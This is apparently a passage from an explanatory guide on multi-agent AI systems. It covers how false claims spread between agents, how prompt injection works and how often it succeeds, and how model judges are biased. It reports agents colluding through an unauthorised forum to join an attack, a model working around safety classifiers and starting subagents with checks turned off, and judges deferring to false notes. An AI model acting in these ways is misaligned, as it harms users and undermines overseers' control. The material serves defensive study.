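The same agents can amplify a false claim or correct it, depending on who reads whom. If five agents all read each other, each reads four others, and ρ(A) is 4. If four of them communicate only with the fifth, such as a lead agent, ρ(A) is the square root of 4, which is 2. Suppose β is 10% and δ is 30%. When everyone reads everyone, βρ(A) is 0.4, which exceeds δ, so the claim grows by about 10% per round. With the lead agent as a hub, βρ(A) is 0.2, so the claim shrinks by about 10% per round.

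The real values were far from this balance. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword, let the team talk for five rounds and counted how many agents repeated it. They then chose the β and δ that best fitted the results of 20 trials per arrangement.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents reached |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Hub | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
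| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

With a hub or full contact, βρ(A) was far above δ, and the codeword reached almost every agent. The rule predicts no lasting growth in the chain, where ρ(A) is 0 because nothing an agent writes comes back to it. But β matters more than the threshold in a pipeline, because an error at the start of a chain of five needs to cross only four links to reach the end, and at a β of 0.92 it usually does.

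A codeword also spreads easily because an agent has no reason to reject it, which may explain why δ was almost zero. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

A more realistic error, an outdated notice about where a project's data was stored, produced similar results. The notice was planted in the first agent's instructions in each of six popular frameworks. In five, every agent ended up relying on it, and in the sixth 89% did, even though the teams included reviewers. In the two frameworks with a hub, an error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started at an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16%.

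This seems to conflict with the moon exercise, in which the saboteur did no harm. The difference is probably that the agents ranking the items had formed their own opinions before they talked, whereas an agent in a pipeline may know nothing about the subject except what the previous agent wrote. If agents record their own answers before reading anyone else's, they have something to compare the other answers with.

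Software between the agents can also help. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed facts. It sends back any that contradict the record and, in its stricter settings, looks up uncertain ones. When an attacker planted a claim, the layer kept it out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used almost three times as many tokens as the lightest. Blocking was essential, because when the layer checked claims but let every message through, it protected only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence. The test supplied a knowledge base to check claims against, which many real tasks lack.

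Agents can also draw one another into harmful actions. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research analysed an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Infobae's summary of a November 2026 CNBC report. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum had worked out how to carry out the attack, over 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. According to the researchers, the agents knew this was unethical and outside their task, but expected that helping the forum would be useful.

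### Instructions hidden in outside text

A web page can mislead an agent just as a message from another agent can. In a **prompt injection**, an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request and the page's text reach the model in the same context window, and either can be phrased as an order.

Suppose one supplier's page contains hidden text written for shopping agents. The subagent reads it along with the price and reports that the user's company has already approved this supplier. The lead agent never saw the page, so it treats the supplier's claim as the subagent's finding and instructs the computer-use agent to order there.

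Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, classes tool results, search results and documents as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat any instructions in them as "information rather than as commands". For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what the user wants. Subagents' reports to a lead agent are also conversational inputs.

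Assignments are different because the constitution gives a lead agent the role of an operator or user towards its subagents, so they should normally do what it asks. If the lead agent copies a hostile instruction from a report into an assignment, the instruction gains authority it didn't have on the web page. The lead agent is therefore the most important place to stop it, as the hub was in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

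### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports several tests. One uses 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In others, an automated attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this harsher than real conditions, where attackers don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts may give them away.

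| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Competition attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Competition attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser, attacks by professional testers | 2.64% | 0% |

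The same model can appear almost immune to prompt injection or very vulnerable to it, depending on the attacker. Attack success rates also go out of date. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the competition attacks. In September, after the addition of nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. The best model from another company in that test, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

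In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often on attacks hidden in outside content (3.77%) than on attacks that came directly through the chat (about 0.05%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The high coding figures for Fable 5.1 come from attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handles requests that a classifier suspects are about cybersecurity. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, since the classifier could have diverted the more aggressive attacks. Even so, the safeguard for cybersecurity requests had exposed the system to these attacks, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have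 revealed this.

### How exposure adds up

If each hostile encounter succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n encounters succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Success per encounter | 50 encounters | 200 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A rate of 0.5% is realistic because single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at that rate in July. A model with one-fifth of that rate reaches the same cumulative risk after five times as many encounters.

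The formula uses the number of injections an agent encounters, not the number of pages it reads. An agent that one person uses for online shopping may take years to encounter 200 injections. Abnormal AI's agents investigate about 77,800 suspicious emails a day, so they would encounter about 200 injections daily if one email in 400 contained one.

It also assumes that the encounters are independent. If they were, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed 7.2% of the time. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%, probably because no attack works in some scenarios. The dependence is more worrying across many users. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and if it works on one agent, it is likely to work on others that use the same model. Having copies of the model vote wouldn't help much, because five copies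 that read the same page could all follow the malicious instructions in it.

### Defences and their limits

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, so developers combine several defences.

One defence is to separate data from instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set outside text apart, and has developed FIDES, which controls where information may flow. In a system like FIDES, the harness labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label on everything derived from it. A fixed rule can then block, for example, a payment to an account number that came from a web page, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. But the rule can't check whether a price on the page is correct, and it would also block a legitimate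 payment to a new supplier unless somebody approved an exception.

Anthropic's products use probes to check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The probes produced most of the improvements in the table, but the stronger coding attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes made no difference in the computer-use test.

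Narrow permissions limit what a successful attack can do. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so it helps to split these abilities between agents. In the laptop order, the agents that compare suppliers need neither the user's card number nor permission to buy anything. The computer-use agent needs both, but only on one website and up to a set price. No permission rule would stop a page with injected instructions from making a subagent report a false price.

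Claude's auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Together with the probes, it stopped all 1,100 browser attacks on Fable 5.1. If those attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 0.27%. At that rate, there would be a 42% chance of at least one successful attack in 200 encounters. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might do better.

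Permissions work only if the agent can't change them. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started subagents with the checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task. The harness should therefore automatically apply a lead agent's limits to every subagent.

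The remaining defence is to ask the user before an important action. If users stopped nine out of ten hijacked purchases, a success rate of 0.5% per encounter would fall to 0.05%, and the risk over 200 encounters would fall from 63% to about 10%. This defence works only if the harness can recognise a real confirmation. A web page or a subagent's report can easily contain a false claim that the user has approved, and in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The harness should therefore accept approval only through a button or message that outside text can't imitate. It should also copy the supplier and total into the request from the checkout page, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may describe the purchase wrongly.

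## How a model judges another model's work, and how accurate it is

A user can approve an occasional purchase, but nobody has time to read every report and run an assistant produces, so a model judge does most of that checking. The judge also makes mistakes, so a developer can rely on its verdicts only after measuring how often it passes good work and how often it passes bad work.

### One judgement, step by step

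Anthropic's judge for Claude Research makes one model call per output. It compares the agents' work with a rubric of five criteria.

| Criterion | Question for the judge |
| :- | :- |
| Factual accuracy | Do the claims match the sources? |
| Citation accuracy | Do the cited sources match the claims? |
| Completeness | Does the report cover everything the user asked about? |
| Source quality | Did the agents use primary sources rather than weaker secondary ones? |
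| Tool efficiency | Did they use the right tools a reasonable number of times? |

The judge gives a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail. Anthropic also tried several judges to evaluate the components separately, but a single call was more consistent and agreed better with human judgments. Anthropic published no figures for this. The method worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which three drug companies spend the most on research. For that question, the judge only had to check whether the report named the right companies.

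The developer also decides which evidence the judge sees. The first four criteria concern the report and its sources, but the fifth requires a record of the tool calls. The grading feature for developers' own agents hides the agent's reasoning from the judge, but the judge still needs the sources. *Outcomes*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, mentions quotations that differ from the original as one fault, and a judge cannot detect these from the report alone.

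Anthropic advises developers to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgements. For the laptop order, a criterion such as "recommends a good offer" leaves nearly everything to the judge. A better criterion, which specifies what to check, is "gives each supplier's total with tax and shipping, and quotes the line from the checkout page".

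The verdict can take three forms.

| Form | What the developer learns | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Pass or fail | Whether the work meets a standard | It doesn't show how close the work came |
| Score | How good the judge thinks the work is | Judges use the same scale differently |
| Paired comparison | Which of two pieces of work is better | The winner may still be bad, and the order may influence the choice |

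Judges can use the same scale very differently. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then had each model score all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 gave them an average of 6.0, although the two scored largely the same selections. Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick also put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, so they barely distinguished good selections from bad ones.

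Two numbers matter most for a judge that passes or fails work. The **true-pass rate**, s, is the share of correct work that the judge passes. The **false-pass rate**, f, is the share of wrong work that it passes. A perfect judge has an s of 1 and an f of 0. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. If 80% of the work is correct, a judge that passes everything is 80% accurate, but its f is 1.

### Where Claude is the judge

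Anthropic's grading feature gives developers a judge, but other companies have built their own, including two that Anthropic cites as examples. Descript, which makes video-editing software, uses model judges with criteria written by its product team and periodically compares their verdicts with people's. Bolt AI uses judges to assess whether its agent followed instructions and browser agents to test the finished apps.

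Behavioural audits also use model judges, but to look for harmful behaviour rather than to measure task completion. Anthropic uses auditing agents to test models in long, adversarial conversations. In Petri, an open-source audit tool Anthropic released in 2025, one model conducts the conversations and another scores the transcripts.

Researchers also use Claude as a judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate 2,500 answers on traits such as caution and verbosity.

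Much of the appeal of model judges is their low cost. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers each, or about two cents per score. They estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

### Order and length

A judge comparing two answers may choose differently when they swap places. KC (2026) measured this in *BabelJudge* by pairing good reference answers with damaged copies, for example with changed numbers or the end cut off, so that the better answer was known in advance. The judge, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, saw each pair in both orders.

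On English pairs, the judge chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often when that answer came first. It gave the same verdict in both orders on only 63% of pairs. Most of this inconsistency is probably noise rather than position bias, because two independent verdicts that are each right 81.5% of the time would agree on only about 70% of pairs. The figures are rough because the test used only ten reference answers per language.

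Yang and colleagues' data allow an estimate of how often more capable models make the same choice when the order of the answers is reversed. The researchers had 20 models compare pairs of answers that two other judges had scored as about equally good. For pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own, they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. A judge unaffected by the order would do so in about half of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42%, which implies that it made the same choice in both orders in about 84% of pairs. The corresponding estimates are about 67% for Grok 4 Fast and only 21% for DeepSeek-R1. Pairs of equal quality are the hardest case, because the judge has little besides the order to base a choice on.

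The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only when both verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls and produces more ties, but a tie is a fair result when the judge's verdict changes with the order.

The order of the answers matters only in comparisons, but length can also influence the score of a single answer. KC lengthened some of the damaged answers by repeating sentences, which made them worse. The judge still preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%).

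Contreras seems to offer stronger evidence. The judges' ratings of how verbose a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But the human ratings were noisy. Their estimated reliability was 0.31, where 1 would mean that a second group of raters reproduced them exactly. Correcting for that noise gives

0.44 / √0.31 ≈ 0.79

so people may respond to length almost as strongly as the judges do. The ratings were also of verbosity, not quality, and a judge that recognises a long answer doesn't necessarily reward it.

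A developer can measure a judge's bias toward longer answers by having it score an answer and a padded copy of it. If the copy scores higher, the developer should state in the rubric that length earns no credit, then repeat the test to see whether that helped.

### Does a judge prefer its own work?

A model judge that chooses its own answer may be favouring itself, or it may have written the better answer. Many older measurements could not separate the two cases. Newer studies that try to compare answers of equal quality find less favouritism overall, but large differences between judges.

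In Yang and colleagues' study, each model also compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models. The researchers measured bias by taking the rate at which a model chose its own answer and subtracting a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated target answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models' work. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 models, with eight favouring their own answers and nine favouring others'. The average bias across all 20 was only about 2 percentage points in a model's own favour.

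These results depend on the two judges that decided which answers were equally good, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their scores correlated at only 0.66. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself even if it judged accurately. Human experts grouped some of the hardest answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs.

Chae and colleagues had models judge their own and each other's selections from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Before any correction, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others on the seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of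 each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding the two judges that hardly distinguished between selections.

Together, the studies suggest that models don't generally prefer their own work, but that some judges are strongly biased for or against it. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge or, more simply, do what Contreras did and never let a judge rate models from its own maker.

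Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt that required the judge to say which answer was better on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. Among models with a large bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method is compatible with Anthropic's preference for a single call, since one judge can go through all five criteria in the same reply.

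### Labels that name the author

A judge's score can depend more on who it is told wrote something than on who actually wrote it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described the same selections either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. Compared with no label, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 0.28 points more to work labelled as its own and scored work labelled as another model's about the same. GPT-5.5 scored work labelled as its own about the same and gave 0.34 points less to work labelled as another model's.

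The effect was smaller for research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1. A harness can easily create this bias by accident if it asks a model to check "your previous answer". It is safest to leave out names and descriptions of the author.

A judge's explanation rarely reveals that a made-up detail influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up details, such as dates, to pairs of answers, then swapped the details and checked whether the verdict changed. On factual questions, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 between the two answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. For Claude 3 Haiku judging creative writing, the change was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its explanations.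 Gemma 3 mentioned them in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 37 points.

These judges are old, so current models may react less to details that should be irrelevant. The method is still useful because it doesn't rely on the judge's explanation of its verdict. If swapping one of those details changes the verdict, the judge is using that detail.

### Panels of judges

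Using a panel of judges can reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each passes 90% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work. If their errors were independent, the panel would pass 97% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work. Correlated errors reduce this gain, as they do when agents vote.

Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that people would agree with it. Contreras compared the three-model panel with 151 human raters. Across five traits, the panel's average ratings of the 25 models correlated with the human averages at 0.51, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution. This result is better than it seems, because noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect judge to about 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the trait.

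More worryingly, models' questionnaire answers about how responsive and engaged they were correlated with the panel's ratings at 0.53, but with people's ratings of the same models at only 0.18. Language models may therefore share an idea of a good assistant that people don't. This finding is tentative because it comes from one test on 25 models (p = 0.04). If it holds, adding judges would make the panel's scores steadier without bringing them closer to human opinion.

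### Judges that can inspect the result

A judge with tools can query the database or run the program instead of relying on the agent's account. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having tools protects the judge from being swayed by a misleading remark.

In one example, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. A judge counted the new rows, spot-checked several and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. The researchers then ran the judge again after adding a false claim to its instructions that a domain expert had verified the agent's failure. The judge confirmed the 200 rows and acknowledged that the evidence strongly pointed to success, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict.

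The full study covered nearly 1,000 agent runs involving databases, files, web research, terminal commands and software repair. Exact checks or reference labels gave the correct verdict for each run. Four judges graded every run three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted their majority verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
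| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The judge that was most accurate without notes became the least accurate when notes contradicted its correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage because it had produced the software repair and terminal runs itself, but on the other three sets of tasks it still abandoned only 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Opus 4.7.

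Even the accuracy without notes is modest for judges with tools, and it somewhat overstates how well they judge. About half of the runs were software repairs, most of which had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have done well on them.

#### Why the judges gave way

Three models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run and voted on what had gone wrong. For the two Claude judges, the main cause was deference, in which the judge found the right answer but then sided with the note. Deference accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's.

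In other cases, the judge made up a reason or stopped looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but created a table of 12 invented ones and analysed that. Without a note, the judge compared the table with the database, used 30 tool calls and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated it 95% complete.

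Among the Claude judges, verdicts were more likely to flip in runs where the judge took more steps. The extra investigation may not have caused the errors, since difficult runs take more steps and leave more room for doubt, and a judge that finds a contradiction may keep trying to resolve it. Still, the pattern suggests that telling the judge to look harder won't be enough.

The wording of the note strongly affected the judge's verdicts. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 had to identify which of seven or nine kinds of error a failed run contained. When a note from a "domain expert" named every kind, the model marked 80% of those it had previously left unmarked. It marked 38% when the same claim came from an earlier model judge. Notes that said "definitely" had almost three times the effect of notes that said "possibly". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run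 overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

False reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five sets of tasks. On the database tasks, false reports of failure overturned 61% of correct passes, while false reports of success overturned 34% of correct fails. At that rate, a judge that normally passes 90% of correct work (s = 0.9) would pass about 35% of it.

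#### Warning the judge

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies, and the best was a single sentence telling the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts. With that sentence, Sonnet 4.6 gave up 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but the note also corrected fewer of the wrong verdicts (12%, down from 30%).

The warning is still worth adding. Sonnet's verdicts are right about three times as often as they are wrong, so in 100 cases the warning would save about ten correct verdicts and prevent about five corrections. Only about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation anyway. The researchers knew what kind of note to expect when they wrote the warning, so it may work less well against other cues.

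Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion only reduced the loss from 18% to 16%, which makes sense if the judge already has the evidence and ignores it. A harness could instead hide earlier verdicts from the judge until it has recorded its own, then require new evidence before accepting any change. Brown and colleagues didn't test this, but it would at least show the developer when an earlier opinion had changed the verdict. If a cheap judge screens work for a better one, it should likewise pass on the evidence it found without its verdict.

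### Judging a computer-use run

A computer-use agent leaves several kinds of evidence, and none of them is sufficient for every task.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Final screenshot | What was on the screen at the end | A second laptop ordered ten steps earlier |
| Whole trace | How the agent got there and what else it did | Effects that never appeared on the screen |
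| State of the system | Whether the order exists, and for what | Whether the user wanted that laptop |

A final screenshot takes little work to judge but is easy to misread. A page may say "Thank you for your order" even if the payment later fails. Anthropic describes how two established tests avoid this problem. Neither needs a model to judge whether the screen looks right. WebArena, a test of browser agents, checks the website's records for the order when a task should have created one. OSWorld's scripts inspect files, settings and databases after the run.

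Seeing the whole trace helps the judge assess tasks that such scripts can't cover, but the trace also contains the agent's claims about its own success. These claims can mislead the judge, like the notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment. A misleading line in the middle of a trace had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. Removing the agent's commentary while keeping its actions and screenshots should reduce this risk.

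The judge must then use the screenshots. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images, then score them again with each image replaced by a black rectangle. Without the image, a judge should lower its score nearly to the minimum, because it can no longer confirm the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of the possible amount and Claude Opus 4.5's by 68%, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 19%. At that rate, GPT-5.1 would still give about 7.5 to an answer it had scored 9 out of 10 with the image.

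These were general questions about pictures, not computer-use runs, but a developer can apply the same test to a judge of screenshots by replacing the screenshots with black images. If the judge still passes the run, it is relying on the agent's words.

Judges are wrong fairly often, even when they can inspect the result with tools. In Brown and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct verdict on 83% of file tasks and 74% of database tasks. These tasks didn't involve clicking through screens. Computer-use runs may be harder to judge because the judge also has to interpret images.

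People also disagree with each other. Yang and colleagues cite figures showing that on MT-Bench, an older test of chat answers, two people gave the same verdict 81% to 82% of the time. A model judge that agreed with one person 80% of the time would be doing about as well as another person.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct runs (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). If it grades 100 runs, of which 20 are correct, it passes 18 of the correct runs and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. The developer sees a pass rate of 34%, and nearly half of the runs that passed are wrong.

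In general, if t is the true success rate, the judge passes a share s of the correct work and a share f of the rest:

observed = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed − f) / (s − f)

For the example, that is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), which gives the true rate of 20%.

The judge also makes differences between systems look smaller. If s and f are the same for two systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. With this judge, a real improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 7. If a judge passes correct and wrong work equally often, s − f is zero, so the observed gap is zero and no formula can recover the true one.

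The correction sometimes produces an impossible number, such as a true rate of −7% from an observed pass rate of 15%. Unless this is due to chance, the judge must be passing a smaller share of wrong work than it did when the developer measured f.

### What the correction needs from people

To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of runs as correct or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge then grades the same sample. If it passes 90 of 100 correct runs and 20 of 100 wrong ones, the estimates are 0.9 for s and 0.2 for f. The sample must include runs that the judge rejected, because people can't tell from passed runs alone how much correct work it rejects.

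With such a small sample, the 95% interval for f runs from about 12% to 28%. If the judge then passes 34% of 1,000 new runs, the interval for their true success rate is roughly 10% to 30%. Most of that uncertainty comes from f because most of the runs are wrong, so labelling more wrong runs would narrow the interval much more than labelling more correct ones.

The same 200 human labels can be more useful without a judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen new runs and found that 20% were correct, the interval would be about 14% to 26%. Even a much better judge, with an s of 0.95 and an f of 0.05, would give only about the same precision after correction. A developer measuring one system once may therefore do better to use the human labels directly. The judge becomes worthwhile when the developer can reuse one labelled sample for many later measurements, as long as s and f stay the same.

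A judge's error rates may differ from one system to the next. Suppose system A is right 50% of the time and system B 45% of the time, but B's mistakes are more convincing. The judge passes 90% of the correct work from both systems, 20% of A's wrong work and 35% of B's.

| System | True success rate | f | Observed pass rate | Corrected with A's f |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| A | 50% | 0.20 | 55% | 50% |
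| B | 45% | 0.35 | 60% | 57% |

B looks better although it is worse, and using A's value of f to correct both rates makes the mistake slightly larger.

Several of the biases described earlier could cause such a difference. B might write longer reports, use the same model as the judge, or carry a label that makes the judge more likely to accept its work. A more capable agent could also have a higher f because its wrong answers are harder to recognise. A developer who wants to compare two systems therefore needs work from both that has been labelled correct or wrong, with enough wrong work from each to estimate f separately.

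## Using a judge's verdict to select, retry or stop

In a running assistant, the harness can use a judge's verdict in three ways. It can hold back work that fails (gating), have the agent start again until an attempt passes (retrying), or collect N attempts and keep the one the judge rates highest (best-of-N).

### What retrying gains

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability p = 0.3, and the judge passes 90% of right work (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong work (f = 0.2). If the user receives only work that passes, a single attempt delivers right work with probability ps = 27% and wrong work with probability (1 − p)f = 14%. The judge cuts the rate of wrong work from 70% to 14%, but 59% of attempts deliver nothing.

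If the agent tries again after each rejection, the chance that k attempts all fail to pass is 0.59^k.

| Attempts allowed | Right work delivered | Wrong work delivered | Nothing delivered |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| 10 | 66% | 34% | under 1% |

Retrying more than doubles the amount of right work, and it increases the wrong work by the same factor. The share of delivered work that is right is

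ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 66%

This formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. An attempt that passes has a 66% chance of being right whether it was the first or the tenth, so even unlimited retries can't raise accuracy above 66%.

A better judge can raise that ceiling, mainly by passing less wrong work. Halving f to 0.1 raises the share to 79%, while raising s to 1 raises it only to 68%. A judge that controls retries should be strict, because a wrongly rejected attempt leads to another try, while a wrongly passed one goes to the user.

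*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on 144 pairings of open models, in which one model solved problems and the other judged the answers. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones more closely with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

### Why later attempts are worth less

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p, s and f stay the same. This assumption fails for averages over many tasks, because some tasks are much harder than others.

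Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 30%, and one attempt still delivers right results on 27% of tasks and wrong results on 14%. Five attempts, however, now deliver right results on 43% and wrong results on 40%. The agent soon finishes the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to the tasks it never gets right, where any result the judge passes is wrong. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, this agent should stop after two attempts.

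Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed both the ceiling and this decline in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs until one passed the ordinary tests in the HumanEval benchmark, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the passing programs were correct. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

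Repeated attempts can help much less than a model's average success rate implies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate on problems from a mathematics benchmark was 27% per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

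Iyengar also found that fixed tests miss stronger models' mistakes more often. On HumanEval, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. Both findings can be true because weaker models write more wrong programs. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests pass all correct programs, then at these pass rates 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A developer who upgrades the agent should still measure f again, since the old value may be far too low.

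Gating is a poor choice when there is no second attempt and a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one. In another of Iyengar's tests, an agent repaired 32.5% of software faults in one attempt. When a judge screened the repairs, the figure fell to 25.1% because the judge withheld some correct ones. The judge also withheld wrong repairs that might have broken somebody's software, but the figure doesn't include that benefit.

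### Several checks for each attempt

A harness can require several judges to pass the same work. If their errors are independent, each extra check multiplies the odds that accepted work is wrong by f/s, according to a theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In the running example, a second check would raise the share of accepted work that is right from 66% to 90%, and a third would raise it to about 97%. With three checks, the average number of attempts needed would rise from 2.4 to 4.5.

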